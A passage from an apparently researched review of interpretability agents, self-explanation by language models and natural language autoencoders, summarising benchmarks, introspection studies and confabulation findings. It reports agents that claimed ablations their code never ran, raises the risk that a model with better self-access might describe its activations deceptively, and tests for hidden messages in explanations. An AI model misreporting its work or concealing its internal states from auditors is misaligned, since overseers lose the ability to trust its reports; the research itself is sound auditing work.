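Refinement with GPT-4o-mini took 13 calls and cost $0.006 per feature, 34 times as much as a one-shot label. At that price, labelling every feature of Anthropic's largest SAE would cost about as much as scoring them all by detection.

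### Circuits with known answers

Circuits are harder to explain than features, because the agent has to describe what each part does and how the parts combine. Khan and colleagues built a benchmark from 84 small transformers with 163 components in all. Each transformer began as a short program, so the role of every component is known. Further training made the weights look more like those of an ordinary model. HyVE had to give each component one of five role tags, describe what the component does, and work out the task the transformer performs.

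GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored the written answers, and the lower score counted, which limits how much either model might favor its own work. On a sample, these scores agreed well with human raters' scores.

| Model behind HyVE | Correct role tags | Description score | Tasks identified | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
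| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role-tag scores are less impressive than they look, because calling every MLP a "mapper" and every attention head an "aggregator", without running any experiments, would be right for 104 of the 163 components (0.64). The description scores are a better guide, and the best model reached only 0.59 on them.

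Khan and colleagues also removed the testing stage and let HyVE keep its first hypothesis. The share of tasks it identified fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. Experiments helped the stronger agents, but most correct answers came from the first guess.

Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, identified 31 of the tasks, as many as HyVE did with the same model, so the two agents would seem equally rigorous if judged only by their final answers. But Claude Code intervened on the subject in only 15 of those cases. In 12 it relied on observation, and in 4 it inferred the task from the examples without loading the subject.

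The models ranked differently on a natural circuit, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. People rated each model's descriptions of ten components. Claude got eight right and two partly right, and GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had identified the most tasks on the benchmark, got one right and seven wrong. Some components in this circuit seem to contain the answer but hardly affect the output, and Gemini often treated them as causes of the output.

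### The choices that stay with the agent

An agent chooses the hypothesis, designs the test and interprets the result, and a blind spot it shares with the subject model can affect any of these steps. If both models mistake some invented quotations for genuine ones, the agent would include a few of them among its test sentences, see the feature activate, and wrongly accept the label "genuine quotations". An agent that knew the quotations were invented would see the same activations and reject the label.

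Khan and colleagues scored these choices separately for 17 components. The three closed models' hypotheses nearly always fitted their observations, averaging 1.94 out of 2, though this score doesn't measure whether the hypotheses were right. Their test plans were weaker, scoring 1.71 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude, and some covered only part of the hypothesis. For example, one plan for testing whether an MLP collects spam signals from earlier words included no test of whether earlier words mattered.

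HyVE and SAGE each used a single model for every stage of a run. Dividing the stages between model families might work better. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half its code failed, while Claude's code almost always ran, so GPT-5.4 could plan the tests and Claude could write the code. A second family might also propose a test that the first overlooked.

### Published circuits and remembered answers

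For natural models, the obvious standard is whether an agent reaches the same conclusions as human researchers. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, applied this standard to six published circuits in GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models. Their agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component analysis. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than a version of Claude that received a fixed set of experimental results and answered once.

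The published answers weren't always reliable either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head gave the previous token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time.

Memorisation was a bigger problem. One of the six circuits lets GPT-2 complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". When asked about this circuit without running any experiments, Claude listed its attention heads by layer and number and gave the function of each group. During the analysis it never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit.

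To find out how much Claude relied on its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

Claude's accuracy dropped sharply once α passed 0.7, which would not have happened if it were only reciting, so the experiments mattered. Below 0.7 accuracy changed little, which could mean that Claude fell back on memory or that it could still make out the pattern through the noise.

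Haklay and colleagues also propose a check that needs neither published answers nor a language model. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the subject's output. They swap the weights that determine where a head attends, then separately those that determine what it copies, and measure how far the predictions move:

distance = ½ (√JSD_where + √JSD_what)

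JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of probabilities are. A good grouping puts heads that are close by this measure in the same group. Scores range from −1 (worst) to 1 (best). On the Mary and John circuit, the published grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, the one-shot version's averaged −0.08 and random groupings averaged −0.28. This checks the agent's groupings independently but not its descriptions, so a wrong description of a correct group would not lower the score.

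### Rerunning the research

Another approach is to review an agent's experiments as well as its conclusion. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on work then in progress, Tan (2025) argued that agents could already run interpretability experiments and that the bottleneck had become trusting them. His group's MechEvalAgent checks whether a project's code does what its plan says, whether another agent can rerun the work and get the same result, and whether the findings hold in new settings.

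The group found agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code contained none. One agent's "validation" step checked only whether a component was on the agent's starting list. A reviewer from the agent's own model family can still catch this by reading the code, because it doesn't have to interpret a vague label. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), a later paper by the group, covers 30 pieces of research by people and AI agents. MechEvalAgent's verdicts agreed with those of human experts, and it raised 51 issues that human reviewers had missed. Judging whether a finding generalises is harder, because human reviewers disagree about what that means. Tan also said that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the evaluator.

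Barez, in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, would leave the final judgement to subject-matter experts. If a diagnostic model attributes a patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, a good explanation should let the doctor see that this assumption doesn't fit the patient. An agent would then correct the model, and if the correction worked, that would be further evidence for the explanation. This is a research proposal with no results so far.

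### Are most neurons readable after all?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job, and that researchers should study them directly, with agents running experiments at scale, instead of training SAEs first. Cammarata started OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2's neurons and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of each neuron) had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

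Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years it was a standard case of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, but he now thinks it detects pointed shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that the neuron also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative cases strengthen his explanation because it could have failed on them. In language models, he describes neurons that grow from one use into related ones. One began with the letters "iy", extended to "diy", and then to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

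OpenAI's project counted 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons as interpretable. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that this figure isn't directly comparable with the later 90 per cent, because the subject, the tools and the standard all changed. Hindustan Times gives a closer comparison, reporting that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons. Even there the standard has changed, and Cammarata says the share depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one thing.

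Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* quotes him calling the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He still thinks several of the examples are mixtures of concepts. He also worries that knowing some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture, since a neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with another neuron.

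A capable agent can find a connection between almost any two things, and the step from "iy" to "do it yourself" seems natural only to someone who has seen "diy" in between. Researchers could test Nanda's first objection by mixing passages that activate different neurons, presenting each mixture to the agents as the activity of a single neuron, and counting how often the agents report one main job. If the agents did so for a large share of the mixtures, the 90 per cent figure would be weak evidence about Qwen.

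## Comparing self-explanation with explanation by other models

Agents built on different companies' models also plan different tests and write different code, so comparing them doesn't show whether being related to the subject model helps. To test that, researchers can change only the explainer and keep the subject, training examples and scoring fixed. The privileged access hypothesis predicts that a copy of the subject will then score higher than other explainers.

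*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports three such experiments, on describing features, predicting the effect of changing an activation, and predicting the effect of deleting part of the input. The term "self-explanation" is loose here because the explainer is a fine-tuned copy of the subject model. The subject stays unchanged, so the copy's weights diverge from the subject's during training.

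### Describing features

The main model being explained is Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers insert the direction of an SAE feature, a list of 4,096 numbers, into the explainer's input, as they would for a verbalizer. In the surrounding text they ask what this item means at a given layer, and they train the explainer to answer with the feature's label. The labels come from Neuronpedia, so the explainer, a copy of the model, learns to describe itself from descriptions written by others.

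An explainer with a different internal format needs a translation step. For each layer ℓ of the subject, the researchers add a matrix Π, called a projection, and train it together with the explainer:

explainer's input = Π_ℓ × v

Here v is the feature's direction. For Qwen3-8B, the matrix started as random numbers. For Llama-3.1-70B, whose activations are lists of 8,192 numbers, the researchers also tried a projection pre-trained to turn the small model's activation on a piece of text into the large model's activation on the same text.

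The test used 1,550 features held out of training. GPT-4.1-mini judged how closely each description matched Neuronpedia's label, and a simulator gave each description an explanation score. The simulator also scored descriptions of full activations (the whole residual stream at one token), which none of the explainers had seen in training. All scores in the table are out of 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Judge, features | Simulator, features | Simulator, full activations | Similarity to subject's activations |
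|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy) | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | |
| Qwen3-8B, random projection | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 0.1% |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | |
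| Llama-3.1-8B without training (best of five) | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | |

Closely related models explained features about as well as the copy of the target model did. The 70B model with the pre-trained projection came within about two points of the copy on the judge's score and matched it on the simulator's. Using a different model therefore reduces performance very little on this task if the projection is good.

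On full activations, the copy of the subject model scored 49.7, against 33.8 for the 70B model and 21.1 for Qwen. The 70B model and Qwen both did worse than the subject with no training, and worse than looking up the most similar training feature and returning its label. A full activation mixes many features, and a model that produces such mixtures can presumably read some of their content without training. Explaining full activations is the harder task, and the more useful one for an auditor who wants to know what a model represents at a given moment.

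The last column shows how closely the direction of each explainer's activations matched the subject's on the same text. Explainers with lower similarity also scored lower on full activations. Qwen may still have the subject's concepts despite its similarity of almost zero, but it had to learn the whole translation from labelled features. The comparison may be unfair to Qwen because it never had a pre-trained projection. For the 70B model, pre-training the projection raised the judge's score by ten points and nearly tripled the score on full activations.

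The explainer's general ability also matters. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment with Google's Gemma 2 9B as the subject, the copy of the subject scored 43.5 with the judge and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, but the closely related instruction-tuned version of Gemma scored 57.1. This result contradicts the hypothesis if the hypothesis requires a model to be its own best explainer. The weaker claim that related models explain better than unrelated ones fits the results for both subjects.

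Noisy labels lower all of these scores. The researchers examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero and attributed only about 27 per cent of the failures to clear mistakes by the explainer, and 43.5 per cent to poor Neuronpedia labels. For example, one feature was active on phrases such as "rather than". The copy correctly described comparisons and contrasts, while Neuronpedia's label was about computational processes. On the simulator's test, the copy's descriptions scored slightly higher than the labels (45.1 against 43.3).

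Relatedness also reduced the training data needed. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, 0.8 per cent of the full set, the copy reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final scores, depending on the measure, and Qwen reached between 24 and 66 per cent. This saves little money on feature labels, which are cheap to produce, but it would matter more for explanations that need expensive experiments or human experts.

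### Predicting interventions

In the second task, the explainer predicts the result of activation patching. The subject is given "Paris is the capital of" with a short list of possible answers, and the researchers replace its activation at one token with the activation from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer receives the original text, the position and layers of the patch, and the replacement vector, and predicts whether the subject's answer changes and, if so, to what.

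In the third task, the subject answers a multiple-choice question that comes with a hint, such as "The answer is B", and the explainer predicts what the subject would answer without the hint. This task involves no activations. The table shows how often the whole prediction was correct.

| Task | Subject | Copy of the subject | Other model | Subject without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% (Llama) | 5.0% |
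| Activation patching | Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6% | 41.7% (Qwen) | 3.2% |
| Removing a hint | Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% (Llama) | 8.9% |
| Removing a hint | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.8% | 56.7% (Qwen) | 8.1% |

The copy won all four comparisons. Each model explained itself better than the other model did, so the result cannot simply be due to one of them being the better explainer. Training was essential. Without it, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but the answer changed in about two thirds of them.

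In a control on the patching task, the researchers trained the Qwen copy without the replacement vector. It still got 59.9 per cent right, more than Llama did with the vector, so at least 5.8 points of the copy's 9.9-point lead do not come from reading that vector. The copy can probably work out how it would answer the prompt itself, which is easier than guessing how a different model would. This may also explain the result on the hint task, where the question stays in view and a copy of Qwen can answer it again.

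These two tasks are proxies, because anyone who can run the subject model can patch the activation or delete the hint and observe the true result, as the researchers did to obtain their training labels. The tasks are useful for measuring whether a model can learn about itself, but an auditor would gain nothing from the predictions.

### Is the advantage introspection?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that models explain their own internals better than other models do, but reject the idea that this shows introspection. They argue that a model computes in its own representational space by construction, whereas a different model must first align itself with that space. On this reading, a copy of the model explains it better because of the architecture.

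One account of introspection sets two conditions. First, the model must have privileged access, which this account defines more strictly than the privileged-access hypothesis does. The model's report must depend on internal states that nobody could recover from the input alone. Second, the model must represent its own state, not just use it. Every language model uses its activations when it classifies a review as positive or negative, but this doesn't count as introspection. Similarly, a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation is unusually large could be accurate without any self-monitoring.

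Singh and colleagues also examined two other lines of work, both on models that had not been trained to report on themselves. In one, Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", with labels computed from the model's own activations along a particular direction. The model learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did as well or better, so the task didn't require access to the model's internals. When they shuffled the original sentence labels used to compute the direction, which broke its link with the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell almost to the level reached by always guessing the more common label.

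The other line of work began with Jack Lindsey's 2025 experiments at Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that a researcher had added a concept to their activations. Singh and colleagues added a condition that changed only the prompt, for example by telling the model that it was obsessed with sushi. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported an injected thought in this condition too. They still failed to distinguish injected thoughts from manipulated prompts when given the option of reporting either. The models seem to detect that something is unusual but not what kind of manipulation caused it.

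These findings don't undermine the numbers for trained explainers. Singh and colleagues note that fine-tuning may give a model a special-purpose mechanism it previously lacked. They describe work by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) as the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose flats, refrigerators and holidays for 100 imaginary people, using randomly drawn weights for features like price or size. The model never saw the weights, yet its reports of how heavily it weighed each feature correlated at 0.54 with the weights that drove its choices. Further training raised the correlation to 0.74. An untrained model asked to guess the weights did no better than chance. Even so, the fine-tuned model may have been recalling a stored fact about itself, and an outsider could have estimated the weights from enough of its choices.

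The dispute matters for auditing mainly because it affects what an outsider can achieve. If the copy's advantage comes only from a shared representational space, a better translation should let an unrelated model catch up, and the pre-trained projection already does this in part. Song and colleagues (2025), whose criterion Singh and colleagues discuss, would count a report as introspective only if it is more reliable than anything a third party could produce with the same or fewer resources. A copy that learns from 1,024 examples per layer may pass that test against Qwen but fail it against a large outsider with a good projection. Nobody has yet compared the total resources these approaches require.

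### Explaining behaviour

Two studies from 2026 apply the same idea to a model's behaviour and reach opposite results.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the subjects are 18 models that answer questions like whether a patient has heart disease. The predictors judge a similar case first without and then with the subject's explanation, and the score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

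gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. The researchers then repeated the measurement with explanations from other model families, using only models that had given the same answer.

| Subject's family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Difference (points) |
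|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

The advantage is consistent and statistically reliable, but small. Explanations from other families gave 88 to 95 per cent of the benefit of self-explanations. If predictors start at 70 per cent accuracy, a difference of three points in the table amounts to about one more correct prediction in a hundred. Part of the advantage may come from the reasoning the subject writes before it answers, which the other model does not receive. Gemma 3, the only family without such reasoning, still had an advantage, but it was the smallest.

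Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, investigated odd behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would return in 26 of 30 attempts. When an investigating agent renamed the code's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. Thousands of such investigations produced a set of claims that a particular edit to the prompt would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less.

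The team trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to judge these claims, each about itself and about the other, with 23,944 examples for each of the four pairings. On about 1,400 to 1,500 new claims per subject model, each model judged claims about itself no better than the other model did after training on the same data. All four trained judges matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training for the task and saw only the conversation.

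### Why the results differ

The studies gave the outside explainer very different chances to learn about the subject.

| Test | What the explainer works from | How the outsider learns about the subject | Advantage of self-explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descriptions | Raw internal numbers | Same training examples | Small on features, large on full activations |
| Removing a hint | A question and a hint | Same training examples | 25 points for Qwen, 7 for Llama |
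| Swapped explanations | The question and its own answer | It does not | 1.7 to 4.3 points |
| Prompt edits | A conversation and a proposed edit | Same training examples | None |

In the swapped explanations, the outside model was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the subject model's. Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, and when they do, one model's explanation is a slightly worse guide to how the other will answer new questions. The result is good evidence that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model. It is weaker evidence that an outside model that had studied the subject would do worse, and the advantage of self-explanation disappeared in the prompt-edit test, where the outside model did study the subject.

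The hint results are harder to reconcile with the prompt-edit results, because both tasks used the same pair of models and the outsider received the same examples as the copy. Karvonen and colleagues offer two guesses. A model's advantage in explaining itself may be fragile. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models could predict some properties of their own answers better than other models could, but they found no such advantage on hints with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. Alternatively, a broad task may need more training data, since both models must learn the subject's general habits before either can use finer information about it.

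A copy's advantage over an outside model may also depend on the length of the behaviour. The answer to a multiple-choice question is one letter, which a copy can compute as it reads the question. But it can't compute in advance how often 30 long replies would contain a certain mistake, so it has to rely on general knowledge of how models behave, which an outsider can learn too. Binder's null result on hints counts against this explanation, although it involved a different pair of models. A direct test would keep the same two models and lengthen the answers step by step. If the explanation is right, the copy's advantage should shrink as the answers get longer.

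Two other possibilities seem less likely. The first is that fine-tuning changes the copy, so it ends up explaining a model that behaves differently from itself. But when Karvonen and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its behaviour almost unchanged, its predictions did not improve. The second is that all the predictors have reached the limit of what anyone can predict without running the experiment, which would hide any difference between them, but nobody knows where that limit is.

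### Access and candour

These experiments all measure how well informed an explainer is. They would not reveal a model that reads its own activations accurately but describes them dishonestly. None of the explainers had an incentive to give a false account, and the trained ones learned from examples that outsiders had labelled.

Self-explanations can mislead even when the model has no motive to deceive. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that, depending on the model, about 6 to 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it preferred not to take active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same, so an auditor who asked both models would have received the same misleading explanation from each. In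 most datasets these failures were not concentrated on sensitive characteristics such as race or sex, so the paper attributes them mostly to the difficulty of putting a decision into words. It leaves open what happens when a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

Training a model to explain itself more fully doesn't necessarily make its explanations more truthful. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to explain its behaviour, then tested it on stories from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The user would add their own opinion, and the researchers asked the model why it had reached its verdict. Before training, the model almost never mentioned the user's opinion. Afterwards, it cited the opinion in 84 per cent of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82 per cent of the cases where it had not, so its explanations gave almost no information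 about whether the opinion had mattered. A much larger Qwen model, with 397 billion parameters, distinguished the two kinds of case better, citing the opinion in 61 and 31 per cent of them respectively.

A model's better access to its own internals can also make its dishonesty harder to catch. If another model and a copy of the subject model describe an activation differently, the auditor can't tell whether the copy is concealing something or the other model has misread the activation. Misreading is always a plausible explanation, because the copy is much better at explaining full activations. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* warns that a model that understands itself better might also be better at deception, and recommends checking its descriptions against experiments on the subject whenever the stakes are high. Checking a prediction about patching takes one more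 run of the subject, but a description of what an activation represents is much harder to test because no single experiment settles whether it is true.

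## Models trained to put their own activations into words

A verbalizer writes descriptions of this harder kind. Nobody has a set of correct descriptions to train it on, and training methods differ mainly in what they use instead.

### The first activation readers

The earliest methods don't involve training. SelfIE and Patchscopes insert an activation into a prompt that asks for an explanation and let the unchanged model finish the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that ordinary models can do this to some extent, but that training improves the results substantially.

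For LatentQA, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt used conversations in which an opening instruction set some property, such as the assistant talking about quantum mechanics. They paired activations from each conversation with questions whose answers were known from the instruction, then trained a model to answer the questions from the activations alone.

Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* extended this training to more kinds of data, including examples that require predicting the text around an activation. An Activation Oracle answers any question a researcher types about an activation. In one test, the subject had learned to play Taboo, giving hints for a secret word without stating it, and the researchers used the oracle to extract the word from the subject's activations.

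Outside researchers had more trouble with the method. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) tested the oracles released for Qwen3 models on new tasks. Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and when asked for specifics, the oracles confidently made them up. Many apparent successes came from what the paper calls text inversion, in which an oracle recovers the words near an activation and paraphrases them. Oracles can do this because most of their training consists of predicting those words. For example, if the nearby words are "don't mention the fee", an oracle could answer "yes" to a question about deception without detecting any intention to deceive, and an auditor could have learned as much from the transcript. The oracle is also a capable language model, so it can sometimes work out a plausible answer without using the activation.

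*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) changed the training data to use text that the subject model itself had written, and avoided questions that the oracle could answer by recovering the input text from the subject's activations. The oracles became less vague and invented less, but the gains were modest.

The question can also distort an oracle's answer. Simple rewordings of a question moved the scores of oracles built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues by about 10 per cent in either direction. Asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers suggest that a question gives an oracle something to build a false answer around, which a verbalizer lacks if it receives no question.

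### How a natural language autoencoder learns

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and needs no questions or answers. The verbalizer is a full copy of the subject model that writes an explanation of an activation, which is multiplied by a fixed number and put in the prompt in place of a word. The reconstructor is a copy of the subject that keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear transformation turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation. For most of the Claude work, the activations came from a layer about two thirds of the way through the subject.

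Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the estimate:

L = E[ ‖h − R(V(h))‖² ]

Here h is an activation scaled to length 1, V(h) is the explanation that the verbalizer writes for it, R is the reconstructor, and E stands for the average over many activations and explanations. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − L / E[ ‖h − h̄‖² ]

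The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 minus the ratio of the autoencoder's error to the error from always guessing the average activation h̄. If those errors are 0.18 and 0.60, the FVE is 1 − 0.18/0.60 = 0.70. An FVE of 0 means the autoencoder does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it reconstructs the activation perfectly.

A plain copy of the model writes nonsense, so the verbalizer and the reconstructor first go through a warm-up. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that stopped at a random point and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict the next words. The prompt told it to focus on what the model must be "thinking about" where the text ends. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its summaries are guesses about another model's processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces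 unknown biases. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was typically about 0.3 to 0.4.

After the warm-up, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with small changes to its weights that reduce the reconstruction error. The verbalizer can't learn this way because its output is a choice of words, so it is trained by reinforcement learning. It writes explanations, each of which earns a higher reward the smaller the reconstruction error, and training makes the better ones more likely. A penalty keeps its word choices close to those it had at the end of the warm-up. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

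The warm-up and the penalty keep the text readable. In some early runs without the warm-up, the explanations became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

The method also requires a lot of computation. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on sixteen high-end graphics processors. Each explanation is about 500 tokens long, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. In long audits, someone has to choose which tokens to explain.

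### Anthropic's own checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tested whether explanations contain information that the activation should hold, such as the topic of a text. Scores on five such tests rose during training for the autoencoders of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the Opus autoencoder rose from 83 to 86 per cent. It scored highest on four of the five tests despite having the lowest FVE, so a higher FVE in one model than in another doesn't mean more useful explanations. The researchers note that any language model with access to the original text would do well on all five. The tests track progress during training but don't show that the method finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

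They also tested whether the explanations carried hidden messages to the reconstructor. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points or translated them into French, then gave the results to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only a little, and the drop did not grow during training. Cutting the text to two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered the FVE much more, as expected from edits that delete information.

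The explanations mostly agreed with the SAE features active at the same point, but were often more specific, which made precise comparison difficult. An SAE reads activations in a simpler way, so the agreement is partly independent support for the explanations. The comparison still depends on the feature labels, so it shares their weaknesses.

The least encouraging results concerned confabulation. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the Opus autoencoder's explanations into claims about the input text and judged whether the text supported each one. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. On a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an explanation might correctly identify the subject as the Joseon dynasty but then name a king or quote a sentence that isn't in the passage. Most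 false claims were at least related to the text. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations for neighbouring tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for repeated themes, distrust individual details, and confirm anything important by another method, as they did when they used the explanations in their audit of Opus 4.6. A repeated theme is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbalizer reads similar activations at neighbouring tokens and could make the same mistake at each.

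Claude models served as the subject, the verbalizer and the reconstructor, and also wrote the warm-up summaries and judged the claims. This matters less for claims about the input, since anyone can compare an explanation with the passage. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, using a judge from another company, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on the autoencoders that Anthropic had released for four open models. The judge found that the text failed to support, or contradicted, between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims. This standard is strict, because a claim counts against the explanation even when the text doesn't settle it. Still, the explanation of a passage about a performer called Jonn Hart gave three different real names for him, all wrong.

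Lek and colleagues also used Anthropic's recipe to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B and Apertus, an open 8-billion-parameter model. With these autoencoders, the problem got worse as reconstruction improved. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects had a correlation of 0.78 to 0.96 with the FVE, depending on the model. The explanations also became more informative during training. To test this, the researchers had the judge answer questions about pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", using only the explanations. Early in training, the judge typically gave the right answer two to three times as much probability with the matching explanation as with the other text's. Within a few hundred training updates, the ratio was between three and eleven.

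### Why a false detail can survive

In an invented example of this, a tenant writes to a landlord in November to complain about a broken boiler. The verbalizer explains an activation from the letter as "a tenant's formal complaint about a broken boiler, written in March", which is right except for the month.

Suppose the activation has three perpendicular parts, for the kind of document, the subject of the complaint and the month, with squared lengths of 0.64, 0.35 and 0.01. Suppose also that the model represents months in similar ways, so that the directions for March and November have a cosine of 0.8. A reconstructor that turned every claim into exactly the right direction would then produce these errors:

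| Explanation | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Complaint about a broken boiler, written in November | 0 |
| Complaint about a broken boiler, written in March | 0.004 |
| Complaint about a broken boiler, no month | 0.01 |
| Complaint about a parking fine, written in November | 0.70 |

The false month raises the reconstruction error by only 0.004, which would be hard to detect because a real reconstructor already has a much larger error (0.18 in the earlier illustration). The explanation with the wrong month also scores better than the one without a month, because March is closer to November than no month is, so training can reward a guess. Anyone comparing this explanation with the activations of the right letter and a thousand others would still pick out the right one.

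Anthropic's data fit this account. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from explanations and found that deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy. The reconstructor is therefore a weak check on individual claims, and false claims can still help it if they are related to the text.

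*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) extends the objection beyond facts about the text. It considers an explanation that links an activation to words such as "sorry" and then adds that the model is choosing to soften bad news. The first half identifies the activation, and the second describes its role. If the first half is enough to rebuild the activation, then deleting the second half, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would make the reconstruction little or no worse. Telling the true account from the false one would require changing the activation and observing how the subject model behaves. Auditors mostly want to know the activation's role, but Anthropic's count of false claims doesn't cover descriptions of it, because transcripts don't record what a model was deciding.

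In the rabbit experiment, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in an explanation and steering the subject model with the resulting difference in the reconstruction changed the rhyme. This suggests that at least some words in an explanation correspond to something the model uses. Šekrst and Geld answer that the word identifies a state, but the evidence for the state's role comes from the change in the poem, which is a separate experiment. That seems right, and it makes the same procedure useful for testing claims about an activation's role. They propose editing such a claim and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the reconstruction score gives the claim no support. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts.

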